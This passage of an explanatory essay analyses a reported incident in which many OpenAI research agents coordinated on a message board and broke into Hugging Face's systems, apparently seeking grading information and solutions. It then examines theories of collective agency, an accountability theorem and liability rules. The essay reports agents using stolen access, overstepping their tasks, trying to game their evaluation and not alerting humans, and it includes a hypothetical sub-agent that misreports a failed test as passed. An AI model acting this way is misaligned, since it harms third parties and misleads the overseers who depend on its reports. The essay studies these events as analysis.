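An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment of this kind, reasoning that "We should obey collective". It then tried to postpone it for two hours. Another agent asked it to "please honor commit", arguing that KAM1196A was going to fail anyway and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A did not want to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided that fairness and the value to the others favoured keeping its word. The investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

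If it did, it kept a promise that wasn't backed by a contract or deposit, which the models Shi and colleagues tested often failed to do. But KAM1196A thought it had little to lose. Another agent with a very large budget also agreed to end its run early, after concluding that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". An agent that still thought it would probably pass set up a risky experiment but deleted it minutes before submitting its work, because the danger to its own task outweighed the likely benefit to the group. Agents seem to have cared about the group, but these cases don't show how many would have given up a good chance of success to help it.

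Most help required less of the helper than this. Agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. The investigators noticed no free-riding and found only a few explicit trades, such as one agent offering to watch over another's task in exchange for the same.

### Conflicts and refusals

The conventions did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten shared work despite its HOLD. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent and decided to restore its own version and post a VETO.

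On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

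Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some doubted that it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One stayed out because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. In OpenAI's report, quoted in *Deviant Machines*, one agent called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't".

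A veto did stop one plan. An agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to some data. Another agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent complied.

The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One decided that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to do it. Some instead took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

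### When the coordinators' runs ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. Early that day, all eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs, because so many stopped together, but they don't know why.

Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. This is weak evidence that the group depended on its leaders, since many ordinary members stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped with the grading. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

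The board outlasted these coordinators. On 13 July, another agent took on an important coordinating role and began signing its messages. After that date, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures. Like a joint buyer that carries on after C leaves, the board kept its messages and many of its conventions. It is harder to say whether it kept its goals, because the investigation ended with the events of 13 July.

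OpenAI agents had started using another message board in May, on an obscure German wiki page, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Researchers later found about 18,000 messages there, in which the agents called themselves a "swarm". Groups like this can evidently form more than once, without the same founder.

### Applying the five views

The view that a representative makes many agents one does not fit this case, although the agents delegated constantly. Hobbes's subjects authorise their sovereign to act for them, but an agent that accepted work from PHASEONE took on a job without authorising PHASEONE to act for it elsewhere. The agents also had no authority of their own to pass on. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that they took "dangerous actions that no human directed". A supplier can trace the joint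 buyer's mandate to three clinic managers, but anyone who traced an order to attack Hugging Face would reach another agent, with no principal behind it who had approved the attack.

The group also had no common decision procedure, with no list of members, no vote and no settled way to choose between rival plans. One agent's objection could stop an email, while another plan went ahead after 40 seconds of silence. The agents did reach common judgments, but mostly by reading and copying one another. Hundreds of them spent days trying to satisfy a check on their work that OpenAI was not making. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes between coordinating well, having accurate beliefs and staying within one's authority. Signatures can help with coordination, but a signed message may still contain a mistake or an order that nobody had the right to give.

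Such judgments can spread without a group agent to hold them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses these agents as an example for models in which each member of a large population responds to what the population as a whole is doing. In such a model, nearly every member can change course within hours without the population having decided anything. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the spread of unsafe strategies to an epidemic and points out that seeing agents converge does not reveal why they did. The records also cannot replace the formal test for collective agency, since they show only what the group did once.

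The agents came closer to having merged goals, because almost all were copies of one model and many wanted the same thing. But each still had its own task, and the agent that deleted its experiment put its own task first. Their reasons for attacking also varied. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, GPT-5.6 Sol classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the grading and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' work. The investigations also differ about the motive. According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face's analysis suggested an attempt to get reference solutions, while OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had correct answers.

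The case is therefore weak evidence about A, B and C, whose goals conflict. An agent that helped to find a general way of passing could expect to benefit from it too. No outsider offered members a private gain for harming the others, as a supplier might by offering A a discount. Trades and free-riding were rare, which suggests that the group didn't depend on a bargain to stay together, but this doesn't show that agents with opposed goals could do without one.

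If having the same owner makes many agents one, then the 1,200 agents count as one because OpenAI ran them all. This view gives Hugging Face someone to complain to. But it also includes the tens of thousands of other agents that OpenAI launched for the same tests, most of which never used the board, so it cannot explain how the 1,200 differed from the rest.

Collins's narrow definition of a coalition fits the group fairly well, because its members openly shared a goal and worked towards it together. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that David Rein, a METR researcher who did not work on the investigation, called the group a "complex mini-society", and that Andrew Hall of Anthropic was struck by how far the agents put collective efforts before individual goals. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months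 earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her estimate is a personal judgment about danger, and a coalition could be as dangerous as a single agent.

### Authority with nobody to answer for it

If the group was a coalition, Collins would say it could not bear duties of its own. In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about responsibility by another route. Grinbaum distinguishes the message board, which only stored messages, from "the Board", the social order that the agents created by using it. Nobody designed the Board, but it lasted while its members came and went, it had different roles, and its demands gave agents reasons to act. KAM1196A, for example, hesitated over its promise but still treated it as a reason to go ahead. Grinbaum uses the agents' written reasoning as a record of the reasons they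 gave, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

He places the Board somewhere between a statistical aggregate and a corporate agent. It had practical authority over its members, but its membership kept changing, and it had no unified way of making decisions and no institution through which others could hold it responsible. He compares it to queues and markets, which exist only because of what people do but still constrain them. The comparison supports his caution, because a queue can make people wait but it would make no sense to fine one.

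The title of Grinbaum's paper refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels plan a forbidden act on Mount Hermon. Their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to bear the punishment alone, so they all swear an oath that binds them to the plan and makes them share the blame. Grinbaum finds no such moment in the Board's records. He warns that people will be tempted to invent one, or to treat PHASEONE as the leader who planned everything, although it was not the main coordinator of the attack. Blaming a "rogue AI collective" could also distract from the people who designed, launched and supervised the agents. Grinbaum thinks these people must account for their choices, even if none of them intended what the agents did together. Any legal obligations OpenAI may have are a separate matter.

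Investigators with OpenAI's records could identify the Board's members more easily than the Board itself. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them. Many agents had also written down their reasons. But accountability also needs an effective sanction, which is much harder to find here. OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident and restricted access to it. This stops new copies from running, but it came too late to influence the agents that had already finished. An earlier threat to shut down individual agents might not have worked either, since some had been willing to end their own runs for the group.

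## Tracing and dividing responsibility after a harm

OpenAI ran every agent in the July attack, so Hugging Face had one company to complain to once it knew whose agents they were. People harmed by the three clinics' joint buyer might face three owners, several developers and a chain of agents, each relying on the one before. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility in systems of AI agents cannot be clearly attributed or enforced under current designs, and that it spreads across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another.

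### A batch of faulty gloves

Suppose the joint buyer needs surgical gloves and A, B and C divide the work. A appoints a sub-agent to have a laboratory test the gloves for leaks. The gloves fail the test, but the sub-agent reports that they passed. B relies on the report and recommends the supplier. C, which is supposed to check quality, approves the order without opening the laboratory's file, and the joint buyer places it. Several patients catch infections and are owed 90,000 in compensation. The supplier would normally have to pay, but it has gone bankrupt.

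B and C could each have compared a sample of the report's figures with the file. Either check alone would have missed a third of the faulty boxes, but together they would have caught them all.

| | Part in the harm | What could have prevented it | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's sub-agent | Misreported the test | An accurate report | None |
| A's clinic | Its agent appointed the sub-agent | Repeating the test, at a cost of 2,000 | 10,000 |
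| B's clinic | Its agent relied on the report | B's check, at a cost of 700 | More than 90,000 |
| C's clinic | Its agent approved the order | C's check, at a cost of 400 | More than 90,000 |
| Developer of the sub-agent's model | May have trained it badly | Better training or testing | Plenty, but its contract may exclude claims |

All three managers had authorised the joint buyer to buy gloves, so each clinic is an author of the order in Hobbes's sense. Nobody authorised a false report, though A's manager did allow A to delegate the test. Every hand-over was therefore authorised, but the agent that made the first mistake has no money, and the clinic responsible for it has very little.

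The developer's part is the hardest to assess. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing a harm through five layers of human choice, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. These are the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. For example, the developer might have rewarded the model for finishing tasks rather than for accuracy, and A's clinic might have ignored earlier false reports.

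### The Accountability Horizon

There may be no acceptable way to divide responsibility when enough agents are involved. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that, in groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four basic requirements once the AI agents are autonomous enough.

In their model, an AI agent's conduct is a mixture of a policy aligned with its human supervisor and the agent's own policy, which depends on private information. The agent's executive autonomy is the weight on its own policy. Its epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the uncertainty about its beliefs that would remain for someone who knew the supervisor's beliefs. Its compound autonomy is the product of the two. For example, an agent that follows its own policy 80% of the time and has an epistemic autonomy of 0.75 has a compound autonomy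 of 0.6.

The requirements apply to every type of outcome:

- Attributability: a party bears responsibility only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: a party's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share reaches some minimum above zero.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

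The theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. Let n be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and L the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in these loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that the requirements conflict whenever L exceeds a threshold of 1 − 1/n, which they call the Accountability Horizon. This threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

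The proof starts from an outcome that only the loop's members can affect. By attributability, only they can be responsible for it. Each member has to predict the others' conduct to foresee the outcome, but part of an AI agent's conduct depends on beliefs that the others cannot see. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can therefore give the outcome a probability above 1 − L. Foreseeability then limits each share to 1 − L, so the members' shares add up to at most n(1 − L). Completeness requires

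n(1 − L) ≥ 1

and this fails when L is above 1 − 1/n. If a loop has three members and L is 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody.

In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender form a loop with a physician. The two models have compound autonomies of 0.255 and 0.175, so L is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.67. The results of a simulation of 3,000 random groups matched the theorem, but they acknowledge that the simulation tests only whether the model is internally consistent. They leave measuring the autonomy of deployed systems to later work.

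The theorem does not apply to the faulty gloves, no matter how autonomous the agents are, because information passed in only one direction, from the sub-agent to the joint buyer. If A's manager had read complaints about each delivery and changed the sub-agent's instructions in response, the manager and the four agents would have formed a loop of five, with a threshold of 0.8.

### Testing the requirements

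The foreseeability requirement is the easiest to reject. Suppose a manager drives home drunk, knowing she has a 5% chance of hitting a wall, and hits it. Nobody else affected the outcome, yet the requirement limits her share of the responsibility to 5% and assigns the other 95% to no one. The four requirements therefore conflict even in a case with one person, no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1, and here they add up to 0.05.

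They draw the requirement partly from proposals to make a defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. That probability is different from the chance, beforehand, that the harm would happen. After the crash, it is certain that the manager caused the damage, although the crash was unlikely when she set off.

The limit of 1 − L on foresight also fails in simple cases. If only a loop's members can affect whether gloves leak, then only they can affect whether the gloves hold. With L at 0.7, each member would have to give each outcome a probability of at most 0.3, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The limit can be met only if there are more types of outcome. This suggests that the difficulty comes from requiring people to foresee improbable outcomes, whether or not the agents involved are autonomous.

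Courts also accept liability that breaks these requirements. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrongs at work even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully and could not have foreseen the harm. Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer can owe the victim the full amount, so three clinics could each owe the patients 90,000, although the patients could collect only 90,000 in total. Tibebu and Shemtaga treat joint liability as a precedent for the new arrangements they think highly autonomous systems will need. But courts already use joint liability, so the theorem doesn't show that existing law must fail.

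Attributability is more convincing as a condition on blame, since it seems unfair to blame people for something their conduct did not affect. Completeness is less convincing there, because some harms are accidents for which no one deserves all the blame. Patients still need someone to pay the whole bill after such an accident. The two requirements look reasonable together only if we mix the question of who deserves blame with the question of who should pay.

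Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the conflict disappears if only the group as a whole, and not each member, needs to have caused the outcome. They add that audits cannot remove the conflict while autonomy stays the same. But in their model, a record that lets a supervisor see what an agent believes reduces the agent's epistemic autonomy, so good records can still help.

### What a record can and cannot show

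Dividing the blame for the gloves requires evidence of what was passed on at each hand-over. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, argues that three familiar legal doctrines are hard to apply to groups of agents from different companies.

The first covers products made from other firms' parts and assumes that the parts are fixed in advance. An AI agent may choose its helpers while it works, so a court would have to decide whether the agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts the developer never selected. The second, the employer's vicarious liability, requires a principal that authorised the act, but the clinics may not know which sub-agents A appointed. The third, joint liability among wrongdoers, could apply, but the patients would struggle to show which agent caused the harm, and the court would have no evidence for dividing fault.

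Srinivasan would require every hand-over to be recorded, along with the agent that acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. In the glove case, investigators would also need the laboratory's original file, the exact report B received, the model versions and the times. They would need to know whether C could open the file or saw only B's summary. An outsider should also hold a digital fingerprint of each document.

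The record should also include what each agent promised to do. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that investigators can still locate a fault in a complex system if the system sets out each agent's promises in enough detail. If C promised to compare a sample of figures with the file, it broke that promise by not opening the file. If C promised only to confirm that a report existed, the fault lies with whoever designed such a weak check. But the paper warns that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no single endpoint.

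A complete log would show that the sub-agent wrote "passed" after receiving a failed test. It would not show whether the sub-agent lied or misread the file, because the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. It would also not show whether B would still have recommended the supplier if it had received the true result. To estimate that, investigators could give the true result to a hundred copies of B and count how many still recommended the supplier. As with any simulation of an agent, the results could be misleading if the copies noticed that they were being tested.

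The cause may also lie outside the log. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that if agents pick up harmful strategies from thousands of others on a shared platform, their conduct may be impossible to trace to any one human's choices. Even a record of every message the sub-agent received might not reveal which ones led it to report failed tests as passes.

Poor records can also put the blame on the wrong person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to the human who reviews an agent's work and takes the blame when it goes wrong, unless the record shows what she could see. If C's manager had clicked "approve" on a screen that showed only "test passed", the record should include that screen.

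### Dividing the loss by causal contribution

With good records, a court could try to charge each clinic for the harm that its agents' mistakes contributed. But the charges would be too high if the court counted, for each mistake, all the harm that would have been avoided without it. The patients suffered 90,000 in harm. They would have suffered none if the sub-agent had reported accurately, and 60,000 less if either B or C had made its check. The charges would therefore add up to 210,000.

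The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this double counting. It adds the mistakes one at a time in every possible order, assigns each party the extra harm that results when its mistake is added, and averages each party's amounts across the orders. Here A's mistake is the false report, and B's and C's are their missing checks. The harm is 30,000 if only A and B make their mistakes or only A and C do, 90,000 if all three do, and zero otherwise.

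| Order in which the mistakes enter | Charge to A | Charge to B | Charge to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| B, A, C | 30,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| B, C, A | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The shares add up to 90,000, and A's clinic owes the most because no harm occurs without the false report. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention Shapley values as a possible approach but have not worked out the details.

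The result depends on how many agents the court counts. Suppose it treats A's failure to supervise as a separate mistake and finds that supervision would also have prevented all the harm. There are then four parties: A and its sub-agent owe 27,500 each, while B and C owe 17,500 each. The clinic behind A and the sub-agent owes 55,000 instead of 40,000 for the same events. A court can avoid this by treating each clinic and all its agents as one party.

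The calculation also leaves out intent, so a deliberate lie counts the same as a misreading. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes scoring each party's responsibility for a harm on several dimensions and recording the weights. The dimensions might include causal contribution and the duty to supervise. This method makes the judgment easier to inspect, but people still have to choose the weights.

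### Four rules and their incentives

A court or the clinics' own agreement could instead hold all the members jointly liable, charge the principal of the agent that misreported the test, or charge whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The last rule would put the loss on C's clinic because C's check was the cheapest, although that check alone would have prevented only 60,000 of the loss. The table shows what each clinic would pay, assuming that A's clinic had only 10,000 and that the other two would split the rest under joint liability.

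| Rule | A's clinic | B's clinic | C's clinic | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | 10,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Joint liability | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| The sub-agent's principal | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Cheapest prevention | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 0 |

Charging by contribution gives each clinic some reason to be careful, but perhaps too little. Suppose one order in a hundred involves a false report, and B never checks. C's check would prevent an average of 600 of harm per order at a cost of 400, but it would save C's clinic only 250, so the clinic would skip it. Sharing the cost with B's clinic would not solve this, because the check would reduce the two clinics' combined payments by only 350 per order, which is less than its cost. Part of the benefit goes to patients whom A's clinic could not have paid in full.

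Under joint liability, B's and C's clinics would together save the full 600, so they would have reason to pay for the check. They would also have reason to find out whether A's clinic was insured before they joined. But a careful clinic may have to pay for a careless one, which could discourage careful clinics from joining.

Holding only the sub-agent's principal liable gives A's clinic a reason to supervise A, but leaves the other clinics with no financial reason to check anything. Liability also then depends on who counts as the principal. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Lior decides this by considering who was involved, who had the power to supervise and who could directly control the agent. Lior allows for several principals with joint liability, such as a developer and the company that deploys the agent. All three clinics might qualify as principals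 of the joint buyer, even if only A's clinic was the sub-agent's principal.

Charging whoever could have prevented the harm most easily would get C to make its check. But it would also give C's clinic a reason to make C less able to prevent harm. The clinic might arrange for C never to receive laboratory files, then argue that C could not have caught the mistake.

Every rule gives somebody a reason to hide evidence. Under joint liability, all three clinics would gain if the patients never learned where the infections came from. Under causal contribution, B and C would want to expose A's mistake, but A might prefer to keep no records. If a court had no evidence and divided the loss equally, a solvent clinic in A's position would owe 30,000 instead of 40,000. The court could remove this advantage by presuming that a clinic without the required records was at fault.

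The clinics could combine the rules by accepting joint liability to patients and then dividing it among themselves according to the evidence. Patients could then collect compensation without first reconstructing the chain of agents. The clinics, which have better access to the records, would bear the cost of arguing over their shares.

### Courts and statutes in late 2026

Existing law offers no such scheme for AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey published in October 2026, finds that no legal regime yet divides responsibility along the chain from the model's provider to the human reviewer, and that no court has ruled on an AI agent's act as such. In the Air Canada decision, the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so it did not rule on that question. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* points out that this was also a small-claims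 decision that applies only to the parties.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the law applied to the clinics, none of them could argue that the joint buyer acted autonomously, but each could still blame the others. Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

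Member states must put the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including defects that arise as an AI system learns after its release. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect. This presumption helps when records are missing, but the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

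The Hugging Face attack is an early test of the developer's liability. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that OpenAI would have been vicariously liable if an employee had carried out the attack. An AI system is not an employee and has no legal duties, so a victim would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. That could be hard, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means in testing such models, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Weil therefore favours strict liability, which already applies to people who keep wild animals.

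Weil adds that even if the law treated AI systems as having such duties, a company would probably not be liable for everything they did. A nightclub is liable when its bouncer is too rough at the door, but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents in July were pursuing a good result on OpenAI's test, so Weil thinks they resemble the bouncer who is too rough at the door.

The attack may make later claims easier to prove. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo as saying it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that such an incident was foreseeable now that one had happened. He thought a criminal case was unlikely to succeed because it would require proof of at least recklessness. The head of Hugging Face said on 31 July that his company would not sue for the time being.

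On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's laws against computer intrusion and unfair business practices. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST claims OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that the company's employees or officers caused this knowingly or through wilful blindness. LASST also criticises OpenAI for disabling safeguards and giving agents tasks that they could not solve as intended.

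In *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, Constantin (2026) reports that LASST is suing OpenAI for an order against further unauthorised access by its agents. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. Hugging Face is not a party. The complaint cites AB 316 to rule out the defence that the agents acted on their own. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST is not seeking damages, so the court could decide the case without dividing a loss or deciding how many agents there were.

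Developers may also try to pass liability on by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) contrasts one large provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, with a bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October. The bill could make both the developers and the business users of AI agents liable, including criminally, when the agents hack others. A clinic that accepted terms like the provider's might have to bear the whole cost of a developer's mistake, but its patients never agreed to the contract and might still be able to sue the developer.
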